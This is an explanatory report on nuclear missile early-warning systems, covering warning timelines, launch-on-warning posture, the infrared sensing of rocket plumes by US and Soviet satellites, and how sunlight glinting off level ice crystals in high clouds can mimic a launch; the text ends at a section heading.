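# Telling missile launches from sunlight reflections: sensors, false alarms and machine learning in nuclear early warning

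## What must a missile early-warning system decide, and in how much time?

Missile early warning means detecting a missile attack and reporting it to national leaders before the warheads arrive. The United States and the Soviet Union began work on such systems around 1960. According to Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, they were the only nuclear states to deploy full-scale systems, with ground radars and satellites. The satellites carry infrared sensors that respond to the plume, the hot exhaust gas behind a burning rocket engine. Sunlight reflected from high clouds can produce a similar signal, and it probably did in September 1983, when the Soviet system falsely reported the launch of five American missiles.

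Machine learning, in which software learns a sorting rule from examples, looks suited to telling launches from reflections. It also looks risky, because nobody has a recording of a real nuclear attack to train it on and a mistake could contribute to nuclear war. Much of the subject is secret, so outsiders rely on a few released documents, the physics of rockets and orbits, and later accounts by people who served in the system.

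### The flight and the clock

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) has a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides its flight into three phases. In the boost phase, the engines burn for three to five minutes and produce a bright plume. The midcourse phase begins when the last engine stops. The warheads, discarded rocket parts and any decoys then coast through space for about 20 to 30 minutes on a path from North Korea to the continental United States. The terminal phase starts when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 kilometres, and it lasts less than a minute. The full flight from North Korea to Boston, about 11,000 kilometres, takes about 40 minutes.

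Infrared satellites detect missiles by their engine plumes during the boost phase. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, estimate that an American warning satellite detects a typical ICBM about one minute into a flight of 25 or 30 minutes, once the missile has climbed out of the lower atmosphere. That leaves two to four minutes before the engines cut out, so the satellite can inform the judgement only with what it observes in the first five minutes of flight.

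Radar detects missiles by bouncing radio waves off them, so it needs no plume, but it picks them up later because the curve of the earth hides a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. How soon that happens depends on where the radar is. The United States has warning radars in Greenland, Britain and Alaska, well forward of most of what they protect. The Soviet Union put its own around the edge of its territory. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (2003), Soviet planners proposed a two-layer network after 1972, in which satellites and long-range radars would detect American missiles shortly after launch and the radars at the border would detect them later.

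According to Forden and colleagues, the border radars might give Soviet leaders as much as 15 minutes to decide what to do, and the satellites were supposed to extend this to perhaps 30. Podvig (2025), however, holds in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that adding satellites did not significantly change the time available for a decision.

Part of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as warning. The 30-minute figure is measured from the first infrared detection of a missile launched from American soil. A leader who wants radar confirmation still has to wait for the warheads to come over the horizon. Confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, normally infrared satellites and radar, is called dual phenomenology. For a cautious leader, the time that matters is what remains after both have detected the attack. In 2006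 Podvig worked this out for a sample of attacks. In most of them, the United States would have both detections 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might detect nothing until about 20 minutes before impact, and might have both detections only at 15 to 17 minutes, or even 10.

Submarines account for much of the gap. American submarines could fire from waters close to Russia, with flight times of 15 minutes or less, and Russian satellites then could not detect launches from the Pacific at all. These figures describe the forces of 2006, but the geography has not changed. In Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022), the physicist Theodore Postol concluded that, with so little time, Russian leaders will have to give people in the field launch authority in advance if they want to be sure of retaliating.

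The American timetable is longer but still tight. The first US missile-warning radars, in the early 1960s, were expected to give 15 minutes' warning. In 1961 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara assured a senator that this was enough time to assess the warning, hold an emergency conference with the president, send out the order and launch the bombers on alert and some of the missiles. The National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental research group, has published his declassified reply. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, launching takes about two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines, which leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for everything else. In that time, warning crews have to identify the attack correctly and commanders have to brief the president on the options, so the president has at most twelve minutes to decide.

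### Detection, discrimination and notification

US Strategic Command, the military command in charge of American nuclear forces, used Strategic Instruction 534-16 to set out what warning crews do in those minutes. It issued the instruction in September 2011 and released a redacted version in 2018 after a freedom-of-information request from the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, from July 2026, the institute's director warns that a newer instruction may have replaced it and that much of the equipment may have changed (Hayes, 2026). He thinks the basic design still holds, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it.

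Strategic Command splits the work into three steps. One is detection, which means identifying an event, such as a missile launch or a nuclear explosion, against background noise. Strategic Command itself gives the aurora, solar glare and interference as examples of this noise. If the noise resembles a launch, the sensor system or its operator may report one.

Discrimination means working out whether an event the crew has already accepted as real threatens US interests, using features such as its location and direction of flight. Telling a launch from a sunlit cloud is part of detection, the earlier step. Discrimination matters because real launches are common, and nearly everything a crew detects is a real rocket but not an attack. Hayes, drawing on a 2025 video programme, reports that crews at Buckley, the Colorado base that operates the satellites, detect between six and 20 missiles in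 an uneventful shift.

Notification means sending the result to command centers, by computer link or by voice, with the details needed for a decision: who, what, when and where. *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a Space Operations Command directive for the US Space Force units that run the sensors, describes the rest of the chain. These units send their data to missile warning centers and to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that judges whether North America is under attack. Those centers pass processed warnings and threat assessments to the president, the secretary of defense, the Canadian prime minister and military commanders.

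Strategic Command says that in each of the three steps, how well crews do the job is related to how many anomalous reports they produce. They can adjust this relationship, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated." For detection, the reason is that a rule that accepts fainter or briefer signals will catch more launches but also let in more glare, while a stricter rule keeps out the glare but will at some point discard a missile.

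A warning system can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a report of a launch or attack that did not happen, and a missed launch is a real launch that goes unreported. In the instruction, the terms for operators in regional warning units are slightly different. A "false report" is a report of an event that never happened or of a real event that did not meet the criteria for release. A "mission failure" is a missile event that met the criteria but that the operator failed to release.

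### Strategic and theater warning

How to balance the two errors depends on who will act on the report. Strategic warning goes to national leaders and concerns attacks that could call for a nuclear response. Strategic Command requires it to be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous, and allows "little room for error." Theater warning goes to commanders and troops in a region, who may be minutes from being hit by a shorter-range missile. Commanders there have adopted what the military calls "assured" warning. Despite the name, this means they accept a higher likelihood of false reports to get warnings as fast as possible.

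For troops, a late warning is worse than a false alarm, because they may die if they hear of a real missile too late but lose only a little time if they take shelter from one that does not exist. For strategic warning, a false alarm is worse, because it could contribute to a decision to use nuclear weapons.

But the same satellites, and the same ground station at Buckley, supply both regional and national warning. Hayes worries that a fault in this shared equipment could affect both systems together, and that a regional event could now pass within seconds or minutes into a globally centralised warning system. In peacetime, an operator in the regional system must take two separate actions to release a missile report, which guards against sending one by accident. Hayes points out that the site commander may reduce this to one action in a crisis or a war.

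Hayes also objects to the word "unambiguous." He calls it misleading, "if not delusional," to build procedures on the assumption that information will arrive intact, when in the real world it is usually degraded. The point is fair, though Space Operations Command does not claim that any single sensor meets the standard. Its 2022 directive states that the infrared satellites' outputs "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning." Radars, a separate system, help confirm an attack.

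Dual phenomenology means checking a warning with two sensors that rely on different physics, such as a satellite's infrared telescope and a radar. A cloud that reflects sunlight into the telescope does not produce a radar echo like a warhead's, so one natural event is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. How much the second sensor lowers the risk depends on how independent their errors are. Waiting for the second sensor also takes time. During the boost phase, when the satellite can detect the missile's infrared signal, radar often cannot yet confirm or rule out a launch, so someone has to judge the satellite's report on its own.

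### Launching on warning, or waiting for detonations

The harm a false alarm can do depends on how a government plans to respond to a warning. Under launch on warning, it fires its missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the attacking missiles land. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American advocacy group, wrote that the United States and Russia each relied on this option and together kept many hundreds of nuclear weapons ready to launch within minutes. The alternative is for a government to wait until nuclear weapons have exploded on its territory and then retaliate with whatever survives.

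The argument for launching on warning is that it deters attack. As Podvig describes it, an attacker has less reason to strike if he expects the other side to launch its missiles before his own arrive. A country that can launch its vulnerable missiles before they are destroyed is also less tempted to use them first in a crisis.

Officials have worried about launching on a false warning for nearly as long as ballistic missiles have existed. Early planners at the US National Security Council noted that commanders could recall bombers but not ballistic missiles, and judged it essential not to launch missiles on a false warning. McNamara, who had vouched for the 15 minutes, reportedly told a general soon afterwards that the United States would never launch on warning while he was in office. In 1979 William Odom, a White House military adviser, argued that the warning systems were "just not good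 enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack. He lost that argument, according to National Security Archive records. Ronald Reagan later decided that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner," but would deliberately keep Soviet planners unsure.

Soviet procedures, by contrast, favored waiting for nuclear detonations before launching, if Podvig is right. His account rests on a thin record of memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. In peacetime the launch system was physically unable to carry out a launch order. An alarm reached the General Staff labeled by size, such as a single target or a massive launch, and the duty officer connected the political and military leaders in a conference call. If they agreed, they sent a preliminary command that opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff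 then waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear detonations on Soviet soil. The leaders could order a launch only after that confirmation, and they could still decline. In the early 1980s the military began preparing to launch while an attack was still under way, but even this was to follow the first detonations.

If a procedure requires nuclear detonations before a launch order, a reflection mistaken for a launch might trigger the preliminary command, but the launch order would not follow because there would be no detonations. The incident would be serious but survivable. Under launch on warning, the same reflection could lead a country to fire missiles that it cannot recall.

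Not everyone accepts that the Soviet Union would have waited so long to launch. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a leading critic of high alert, argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy as the warning systems improved. Podvig grants that the Soviet system technically allowed launch on warning. Since 2020 Russia has reserved the right in its doctrine to use nuclear weapons on receiving "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking it or its allies, and in 2024 it extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks such wording may serve mainly to keep an attacker guessing, and the evidence does not show whether he or Blair is right.

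The choice of posture also changes the consequences of missing a launch. If satellites miss an attack, a government that plans to wait for detonations loses some preparation time, while one that depends on launching before warheads arrive could lose the missiles in its silos. The second government therefore has more reason to want a sensitive detector, but the false alarms that come with one are also more dangerous for it, because it could launch in response.

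A better detector does not fully resolve this. Podvig argued in 2006 that once a convincing false warning enters the command system, the system goes through the same steps as in a real attack, and little in those steps would reveal the mistake. He thought serious false alarms were less likely in the American system than in the Russian one. But American operators also trusted their system more and might not question its warnings, so the overall chance of a launch set off by a false alarm could be higher on the American side.

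## How does a satellite detect a missile launch?

A missile's plume consists mainly of hot water vapour and carbon dioxide, whose molecules give off light at particular wavelengths as they vibrate. Both gases emit strongly near 2.7 micrometres (a micrometre is a millionth of a metre), and carbon dioxide also emits strongly near 4.3 micrometres. Warning satellites use a filter that lets in only a narrow band of infrared wavelengths around one of these values.

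In the 1950s, engineers knew little about how missiles looked in the infrared. American researchers mounted instruments on large rockets to measure the exhaust, and released others in cylinders that fell through the plume (Price, 2008, *History of Space-Based Infrared Astronomy and the Air Force Infrared Celestial Backgrounds*).

### Why the Earth looks dark

The atmosphere contains the same two gases, but there they are cold and absorb light at the wavelengths they emit when hot. Sunlight reflected off the sea or a low cloud crosses the moist lower atmosphere twice, so little of it reaches orbit in these bands. The air itself is too cold to emit much light at these wavelengths. The Earth therefore looks dark to the sensor, except where clouds reach above most of the water vapour. A plume stands out against this dark background once it has climbed out of the dense air.

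Air near the ground also absorbs the plume's light. In a grazing view, the satellite's line of sight almost skims the Earth's surface. Forden and colleagues estimate that a missile viewed this way becomes detectable at an altitude of 10 to 15 kilometres in the 2.7-micrometre band, but only at 30 to 40 kilometres in the 4.3-micrometre band. This is partly because most water vapour lies in the lowest few kilometres of the atmosphere, while carbon dioxide extends much higher. Forden and colleagues give the same 10 to 15 kilometres for American satellites, which view much of the Earth more steeply and through less air, so these are probably rounded estimates.

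The choice of band affects both how early a satellite detects a launch and how many false alarms it produces. In a band that air absorbs more strongly, the sunlit background is darker, but the missile stays hidden for longer. Absorption at 2.7 micrometres accounts for the minute or so that passes before American satellites detect a launch. At 4.3 micrometres, the missile must climb higher before it can be detected, but the delay does not increase in proportion to the altitude because the missile is accelerating. A satellite using a band with little absorption could detect the plume soon after ignition in clear weather, but sunlit clouds, snow and water would also appear much brighter.

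Some of that first minute might be recoverable. *Plume detector*, a US patent, describes a sensor for aircraft or satellites that responds to narrow emission lines able to pass through cloud and fog, though a patent doesn't establish that the idea works from orbit. The US military may have been slow to look for alternatives. In *SBIRS* (2008), on the nuclear weapons blog Arms Control Wonk, Geoffrey Forden wrote that the Defense Department favored the absorption band so strongly that sensors using other wavelengths apparently struggled to win approval.

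### American satellites and the scan of the whole Earth

The first American attempt was MIDAS, the Missile Defense Alarm System. According to Waldron's *MIDAS*, the first four satellites, launched in 1960 and 1961, detected no missiles, and in 1962 the Defense Department considered the system too unreliable to put into service. A satellite launched in May 1963 worked long enough to detect nine missile launches. Two more, launched in 1966, gathered data for a year and reported 139 American and Soviet launches.

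The Defense Support Program (DSP) followed, launching 23 satellites between 1970 and 2007, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Satellite Systems*. They went into geostationary orbit, about 35,800 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite matches the Earth's rotation and stays above the same spot. Three or four satellites in this orbit can cover almost the whole planet. A DSP satellite spins its entire body, whereas MIDAS turned its telescope in a rotating turret.

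The DSP telescope points slightly away from the satellite's spin axis. A line of about 6,000 detectors sits at its focus, and each detector covers a square roughly one kilometre across on the ground. The line therefore spans a distance close to the Earth's radius. As the satellite turns, the line sweeps around the Earth's disk like a clock hand, once every ten seconds.

This is a scanning sensor. At the rim of the disk, its line of detectors travels 40,000 kilometres in ten seconds, so it views each one-kilometre square there for only about a quarter of a millisecond. It then collects nothing from that square until the next turn.

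A staring sensor holds its view still and uses a two-dimensional grid of detectors, as a digital camera does. Each detector continuously collects light from one patch of ground, so the sensor can register a flicker or short burn that a scan might miss. But covering the whole visible face of the Earth at one-kilometre detail would take more than 120 million detectors, whereas DSP used 6,000. The Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which followed DSP, uses both scanning and staring sensors in geostationary orbit. According to the U.S. Space Force, the scanning sensors provide strategic warning, and the staring sensors watch selected regions for theater warning.

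The DSP detectors also produce far more data than the satellite can transmit. Its radio link carries about one megabit per second, and Forden and colleagues calculate that sending everything would take roughly 200 times that. The satellite therefore removes the parts of the scene where brightness changes gradually and sends down only the abrupt changes that exceed a set threshold, whether they come from a plume or a reflection. This is about half a percent of the data. The rest is lost, so crews on the ground cannot go back and look for a plume that was too faint to pass the threshold.

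### Soviet satellites and the edge of the Earth

The Soviet Union gave its Oko ("eye") satellites the narrower task of detecting missiles launched from bases in the United States. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, describes an elongated orbit that takes a satellite from about 600 kilometres above the Earth to about 39,700 and back in just under 12 hours. Forden and colleagues (2000) put the lowest point at 1,200 kilometres and the highest at roughly 32,000, but an orbit of that size would take less than ten hours, so Podvig's figures look more reliable.

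Once a day, each satellite reached the highest point of its orbit, over northern Europe, where it moved slowly and viewed the American missile fields near the visible edge of the Earth. From there, most of a missile's powered flight would appear against black space, which contains few other infrared sources. Sunlight reflected near the Earth's edge also passed through more air than it would have on a steeper path, so more of it was absorbed. The plume's light took the same long path through the air at first, so the missile stayed hidden until it had climbed.

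Podvig calculates that, seen from the point where an American Minuteman missile burns out, the satellite had to be less than about 12 degrees above the horizon for its line of sight past the missile to miss the Earth. The limit is smaller when the missile is lower, about six degrees at an altitude of 40 kilometres. A satellite met the 12-degree condition for only about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four satellites. The full system had nine, so that more than one could observe the missile fields at any moment and sunlight was less likely to blind them all at once.

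Analysts usually attributed the grazing view to a lack of Soviet sensors good enough to pick out a plume against the Earth. Podvig accepts this as one reason among several:

- Soviet planners did not ask for worldwide coverage, because they did not consider submarine missiles alone a serious threat to their strategic forces.
- A geostationary satellite stationed over the United States would have been out of contact with every ground station on Soviet territory.
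- The early satellites lasted only about two years on average, which made the more expensive launch to geostationary orbit hard to justify.

These reasons explain the orbit better than they explain the sensor. From 1984 the Soviet Union placed Oko satellites in geostationary orbit over the Atlantic, but they still viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle. The first Soviet satellite reported to detect missiles against the Earth's surface flew in 1991, 12 years after the government ordered the system. Podvig blames part of the delay on troubles with Oko itself, but better sensors were probably hard to produce.

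### What outsiders know about the Oko sensor

Podvig uses Russian publications from the early 1990s to describe some of the hardware, including a telescope with a mirror about 50 centimetres across and several smaller telescopes that probably gave operators a wider view of the Earth in visible and infrared light. The satellite sent its images in real time to a control station about 70 kilometres southwest of Moscow. He describes the main infrared sensor only as "linear or matrix," meaning a line or a grid of detectors, so it may not have scanned.

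Drawings of the Soviet satellites showed long sunshades and a body that seemed designed not to spin. Forden and colleagues inferred from this that a rotating mirror moved the image across a line of detectors, probably every three to four seconds. They believe the designers chose an infrared band at either 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres, because American missile exhaust shines most strongly there, but they do not know which.

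They estimated the field of view from the radio link. Russian satellites transmitted about 15 times as much data per second as DSP satellites, and apparently did almost no processing on board. They seem to have reasoned that if a DSP satellite collects 200 times what it transmits, a Russian satellite that transmitted everything was collecting about 7.5 percent as much as a DSP satellite. The Earth's disk covers roughly 240 square degrees seen from geostationary orbit, and 7.5 percent of that is 18, which is within their estimate of 15 to 20 square degrees.

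That result depends on the two sensors having similar detail and scan times. If the Soviet scan took three to four seconds, the same link could carry data for only about a third of that area, unless the picture was coarser. The estimates of scan time and field of view are therefore hard to reconcile, and neither is a known specification.

Because Soviet satellites sent raw data to the ground, engineers could keep a detailed record of how the Earth's infrared background varied from place to place and over time. DSP satellites discarded most of this data in orbit. Forden and colleagues thought such a record could help designers build more sensitive satellites with fewer false alarms.

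### What a launch looks like over time

On the sensor, a launch shows up as a small spot of light that appears, moves, changes in brightness and goes out. Forden's 2008 article describes two causes of the changes in brightness. Low in the atmosphere, unburnt fuel in the exhaust mixes with oxygen and burns, a process called afterburning. The exhaust also strikes the surrounding air, creating shock waves that heat the exhaust further. Both effects peak at an altitude of about 20 kilometres and can then fall off quickly as oxygen becomes scarce.

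The plume then becomes very dim, in a phase engineers call the trough. Forden places this roughly between 40 and 90 kilometres, although elsewhere in the article he gives 70 to 90. There is too little oxygen for afterburning, and the rocket is moving forward about as fast as its exhaust moves backward, so the gas is almost at rest relative to the air and produces little shock heating. At higher altitudes the plume brightens again, because the thin atmosphere compresses the exhaust behind the rocket and creates a new shock wave, which can reheat the gas almost to the temperature of the combustion chamber.

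The infrared band affects how much of this brightness curve a satellite can record. In the 2.7-micrometre band, the missile becomes visible shortly before its brightness peaks at 20 kilometres. In a grazing view at 4.3 micrometres, it would become visible after the peak and close to the start of the trough, assuming that brightness follows a similar curve in that band. If Soviet designers chose the 4.3-micrometre band, they gave up the brightest part of the early flight and some warning time.

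Staging also interrupts the light. A multi-stage rocket drops each stage when its fuel runs out and ignites the next one. Arms Control Wonk (2008) analyses a SBIRS picture in which a rocket's track dims partway along, partly because of the trough and partly because of a 28-second gap between main engine cut-off and second-stage ignition. A DSP satellite would sweep past two or three times during such a gap and detect no plume, so its processing must pick up the track again afterwards.

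Motion also helps distinguish a missile from a natural source. In most cases a missile has left its original one-kilometre square by the time the DSP detectors sweep past again ten seconds later, while most natural sources have hardly moved. An intercontinental missile burns for another two to four minutes after detection, so the satellite can follow it for 12 to 24 sweeps.

The plume disappears when the last engine burns out. According to Price, the warhead is then a cool object that gives off only its own faint heat until it re-enters the atmosphere, when it becomes very bright. While it coasts, its heat is strongest at longer infrared wavelengths, so tracking it through space requires a different sensor.

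A rocket carrying a satellite produces the same sort of track as a missile. In June 2008 the U.S. Air Force (2008) released a SBIRS image whose caption described "a missile launch through the clouds." Arms Control Wonk's *SBIRS HEO 2 Checkout Picture* (2008) identifies the rocket in the image as a Delta II, a space launcher.

### Fuel and size

Most solid fuels contain aluminium, which leaves the engine as burning particles that make the plume brighter at low altitudes. The hot particles glow across a wide range of wavelengths, whereas hot gas emits mostly in bands specific to that gas. Liquid fuels such as kerosene contain no aluminium, but their plumes still contain the water vapour and carbon dioxide that the sensors are built to detect. Solid-fuel missiles also generally accelerate faster and burn out sooner, so they climb above the air that absorbs their emissions earlier but leave the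 satellite less time to follow them.

Some rockets use both fuels. The Delta II in the 2008 picture had a liquid-fuel main engine and solid-fuel boosters, some of which ignited on the ground and others in flight. Forden had to make several approximations to simulate it.

Larger rockets burn more fuel each second and usually have brighter plumes. Forden (2008) used a released SBIRS picture to estimate that a very large booster produces a signal at least several hundred times stronger than the background, before any processing to remove the background. The picture combined images taken over several hundred seconds. The rocket's track was about as bright as the brightest clouds, even though the rocket crossed each pixel only briefly while the clouds added light to the same pixels the whole time. The estimate is rough because the Air Force had altered at least one of its SBIRS pictures before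 releasing it.

Smaller missiles are harder to detect. Their plumes are usually fainter, and a short-range missile spends more of its brief burn in air that absorbs the light. Still, DSP satellites reportedly detected every short-range, liquid-fuel Scud missile that Iraq launched during the 1991 Gulf War.

Outsiders have little data for estimating how bright a particular modern missile would be. To compare a missile's plume with reflected sunlight, Forden used the Titan II, an obsolete American missile, because he had measurements of its plume but none for more relevant rockets.

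## Why can sunlight on clouds look like a missile launch?

A warning satellite registers a launch as a small spot that is suddenly brighter than the dark Earth around it. A cloud can produce the same kind of spot if little absorbing air lies above it and it reflects enough sunlight towards the satellite. High clouds often have little absorbing air above them, but most clouds scatter sunlight in every direction, so only a tiny part of it goes towards any one satellite. Clouds whose ice crystals float level can reflect much more of it towards a satellite, because the crystals act as mirrors.

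### The height of the cloud

Low clouds add little to the background near 2.7 micrometres because they lie under so much moist air. Clouds above about six kilometres are the main source of clutter in this band, and they are common.

Oxygen absorption can be used to measure how much air reflected light has crossed. In *Deep Space Observations of Sun Glints from Marine Ice Clouds*, Várnai, Kostinski and Marshak (2019) used a camera on the Deep Space Climate Observatory (DSCOVR), an American satellite about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. They compared light at a wavelength that oxygen absorbs with light at a nearby wavelength that it does not. The ratio was about 0.6 for a reflection from a cloud north of Australia, at an estimated altitude of roughly 6.5 kilometres, and about 0.35 for a reflection from the surface of the Indian Ocean. Water vapour is concentrated lower in the atmosphere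 than oxygen, so in a water-vapour band the absorption of light reflected from a high cloud should be even weaker relative to that of light reflected from the surface.

High clouds are also cold. Várnai and colleagues estimate a temperature of about −19 °C at 6.5 kilometres over a tropical ocean, which practically ensures plenty of ice crystals.

### The mirror condition

Paper reflects light diffusely, scattering it in all directions, while a mirror reflects it specularly, sending it in one direction. A glint is a bright, brief specular reflection of the sun.

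A level mirror reflects the sun towards a satellite only when the sun and the satellite are at equal angles from the vertical, in exactly opposite directions. If the sun is 30 degrees from the vertical in the south, the satellite must be 30 degrees from the vertical in the north. If the satellite views the cloud at a grazing angle, the sun must be just as low in the sky on the opposite side of the cloud.

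The glint angle measures how far a given view is from this condition. *Multiscale Radiometric Stability Analysis of Water Bodies in Multispectral Remote Sensing Imagery* (2026) gives the formula:

cos θg = cos θs cos θv + sin θs sin θv cos φ

Here θg is the glint angle, and θs and θv are the angles of the sun and the satellite from the vertical. The angle φ is the difference between the satellite's compass bearing and the bearing directly opposite the sun. When θs equals θv and φ is zero, the glint angle is zero and the satellite is in the mirror direction.

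A small change in viewing angle can make a glint disappear. Várnai and colleagues show a glint from the Indian Ocean that was strong in a satellite camera pointing straight down but absent from the image taken by a second camera on the same satellite, tilted by 26 degrees. Waves tilt the water surface in many directions, spreading the reflected sunlight, so users of satellite images often discard everything within 40 degrees of the mirror direction over water. Glints from ice clouds are much narrower and blend into the cloud's ordinary brightness within two or three degrees.

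Cloud glints are narrow because of the shape of the ice crystals. Some cloud ice forms thin hexagonal plates that stay almost level as they fall, so many tiny plates in the same cloud reflect sunlight in nearly the same direction. Forden and colleagues proposed that such a reflection caused the 1983 alarm, though they called this explanation a guess.

### How bright a cloud can get

A rough calculation shows how much the mirror effect adds for one square kilometre of high cloud, about the area that a single DSP detector covers, with the sun directly overhead. A body at the sun's temperature, about 5,800 kelvin, would deliver roughly 37 watts per square metre at the Earth for each micrometre of bandwidth near 2.7 micrometres. The calculation assumes that the satellite's filter is 0.2 micrometres wide and that the cloud reflects 10 percent of the light. The result is proportional to each of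 these two figures.

The sunlight reaching the cloud within the band is then about 7.5 watts per square metre. For a diffuse reflector, the light sent in any one direction near the vertical is the incoming light times the area times the reflectance, divided by pi:

7.5 × 1,000,000 × 0.1 ÷ π ≈ 240,000 watts per steradian

The steradian is the unit of solid angle, which measures how wide a cone of directions is. A full sphere contains about 12.6 steradians. The air above the cloud would absorb part of this light, so the satellite would receive less.

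Few measured plume intensities are available, so a ratio is more useful than this figure. Forden's 2008 estimate for a very large booster was at least several hundred times the background. A diffuse cloud cannot come close to that, because even if it reflected all the sunlight instead of a tenth, it would be only ten times brighter. It might still be mistaken for a much smaller missile, or exceed a threshold set low enough to detect one.

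Seen from the satellite, a perfect mirror in the right position is as bright as the sun. It reflects sunlight into a cone of only 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ steradian, the solid angle the sun fills in the sky, while a diffuse surface spreads the same light over a hemisphere. For equal reflectance, the mirror is brighter by a factor of pi divided by 6.8 × 10⁻⁵, or about 46,000. Perfectly level ice facets covering 1/46,000 of a patch of cloud would therefore match the diffuse light from the rest of it. In a square kilometre, that is about 22 square metres of ice.

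Real crystals wobble, which weakens the effect considerably. A plate tilted by one degree turns its reflected beam by two degrees, and Várnai and colleagues cite simulations that put the typical tilt at about one degree. If the reflected light spreads evenly over a cone reaching two degrees from its centre, the cone covers about 56 times the solid angle of the sun, and the advantage over diffuse reflection drops from a factor of 46,000 to about 820.

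Small crystals also spread light by diffraction, the bending of waves at an edge. The spread is greater for longer wavelengths and smaller crystals. Marshak, Varnai and Kostinski (2017), in *Terrestrial glint seen from deep space*, calculated that plates 50 micrometres across spread visible light by on the order of a degree. By the same formula, light at 2.7 micrometres spreads more than five times as much, or about three degrees. Larger plates avoid most of this spreading.

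The table compares these cases, assuming the light is spread evenly within each cone. The last column uses 300 for "several hundred times the background" and the diffuse cloud as the background.

| Crystals | Advantage over diffuse reflection | Share of the patch needed to match its diffuse light | Share needed for a signal 300 times stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly level, large | 46,000 | 0.002% | 0.65% |
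| Tilted by about 1 degree | 820 | 0.12% | 37% |
| Level, but only 50 micrometres across | 340 | 0.3% | 87% |

A trace of ice could look as bright as a very large booster if its crystals were perfectly aligned. With ordinary tilts, reflecting crystals would have to cover more than a third of the patch, which seems very unlikely for a thin cloud. It would be easier for the reflection to match a smaller missile.

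The assumption of equal reflectance also overstates the glint from the ice when the sun is overhead, because a flat ice surface then reflects only about 2 percent of visible light. But with the sun ten degrees above the horizon, the same surface reflects about a third. The low sun also spreads its light over more cloud, which makes the diffuse reflection nearly six times dimmer without dimming the mirror-like glint. The exact values differ in the infrared, but the direction of the effect is the same. A satellite that looks towards the edge of the Earth is therefore more exposed to glints than the overhead calculation suggests, although the longer path through the air removes some of the light.

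### Glints seen from DSCOVR

Until recently, scientists had little evidence of how often clouds produce glints visible from far away. In 1993 Carl Sagan and colleagues examined pictures of the Earth from the Galileo spacecraft and reported specular reflection from the ocean but not from land. Marshak and colleagues later found glints over land in the same mission's images, including one over Brazil. They suspected that ice clouds caused these glints but lacked proof until DSCOVR began taking pictures in 2015.

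DSCOVR stays near a point between the Earth and the sun, so its camera always views the sunlit face of the planet. The camera photographs through a rotating wheel of colour filters, taking the green and red images about three and four minutes after the blue one. Meanwhile the Earth turns, and the spot where the surface can reflect sunlight into the camera like a mirror moves about 100 kilometres across the ground. A glint at a given place therefore appears in one colour but not the others.

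Marshak and colleagues wrote a program to find these coloured flashes. It kept only places within five degrees of the mirror direction, dropped anything within about 20 kilometres of water, snow or ice, and searched the rest for pixels much brighter in one colour than in another. To avoid mistaking a drifting cloud for a flash, the program compared each pixel with the brightest of the nine pixels centred on the same place in the other colour.

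Between June 2015 and August 2016 the program found 866 flashes, of which 336 were blue, 317 green and 213 red. Their latitudes matched those allowed by the mirror condition almost exactly, moving from about 25 degrees south in December to 25 degrees north in June. The program had already excluded everything more than five degrees from the mirror direction, which makes this match weaker evidence against other sources, such as lightning, than it appears, though Marshak and colleagues consider it compelling.

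Their second test, which is more independent, used oxygen absorption to place the reflecting surfaces at heights of five to eight kilometres, where clouds contain ice. In part of the 2019 ocean study, Várnai and colleagues also avoided the selection problem by measuring the brightness of all cloudy pixels at different glint angles instead of searching for flashes. Clouds in the mirror direction were on average 14 percent brighter in red light and 8 percent brighter in blue, and the excess disappeared a few degrees away.

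Level ice crystals are common. Of 4,106 images, 336 contained a blue glint over land. Land occupies the relevant part of the view only about a quarter of the time, so Marshak and colleagues estimate that roughly one in three images with land at the centre contains a glint from an ice cloud. *Deep space observations of sun glint over oceans* reports that, over oceans, glints appear in about a quarter of the ice clouds that lie where DSCOVR could observe a mirror reflection. With crystals this common, a warning satellite avoids such glints mostly because the sun, the cloud and the satellite seldom line up over a place it is watching.

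A false launch detection needs only one small bright patch, so crystals don't have to stay level over a large area to cause one. *Detection of Ocean Glint and Ozone Absorption Using LCROSS Earth Observations* (2014) judged it extremely unlikely that crystals could stay level across enough separate clouds to fill an area as large as the ocean's glint spot when the Earth appears as a crescent. That doesn't rule out smaller glints, and DSCOVR's cloud glints are generally smaller than its ocean ones.

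DSCOVR's pixels are about ten kilometres across, and Marshak and colleagues report glints at least five or six times brighter than the surrounding pixels. If all the extra light in such a pixel came from a single square kilometre, that square would be 400 to 500 times brighter than its surroundings, about the contrast Forden estimated for a very large booster. But the images can't show how light is distributed within a pixel, and it may well be spread across the whole pixel.

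DSCOVR also records ultraviolet, visible and very short infrared wavelengths, and its glints over land appear where the sun is nearly overhead. Its glint counts show that level ice crystals are common, but they don't measure how often false signals occur in a missile-warning band. In 2017 Marshak and colleagues knew of no published glint observations from geostationary orbit, where many warning satellites are. Militaries may have such observations and keep them secret.

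Glints have already caused errors in civilian software. *Impacts of Sun Glint off Ice Clouds on DSCOVR EPIC Cloud Products* (Varnai, Marshak and colleagues, 2024) reports that they often cause the automatic processing to overestimate clouds' thickness and height. *Operational Detection of Sun Glints in DSCOVR EPIC Images* (2021) describes a data product that DSCOVR's operators now routinely release to mark glints.

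### The dispute over MIDAS
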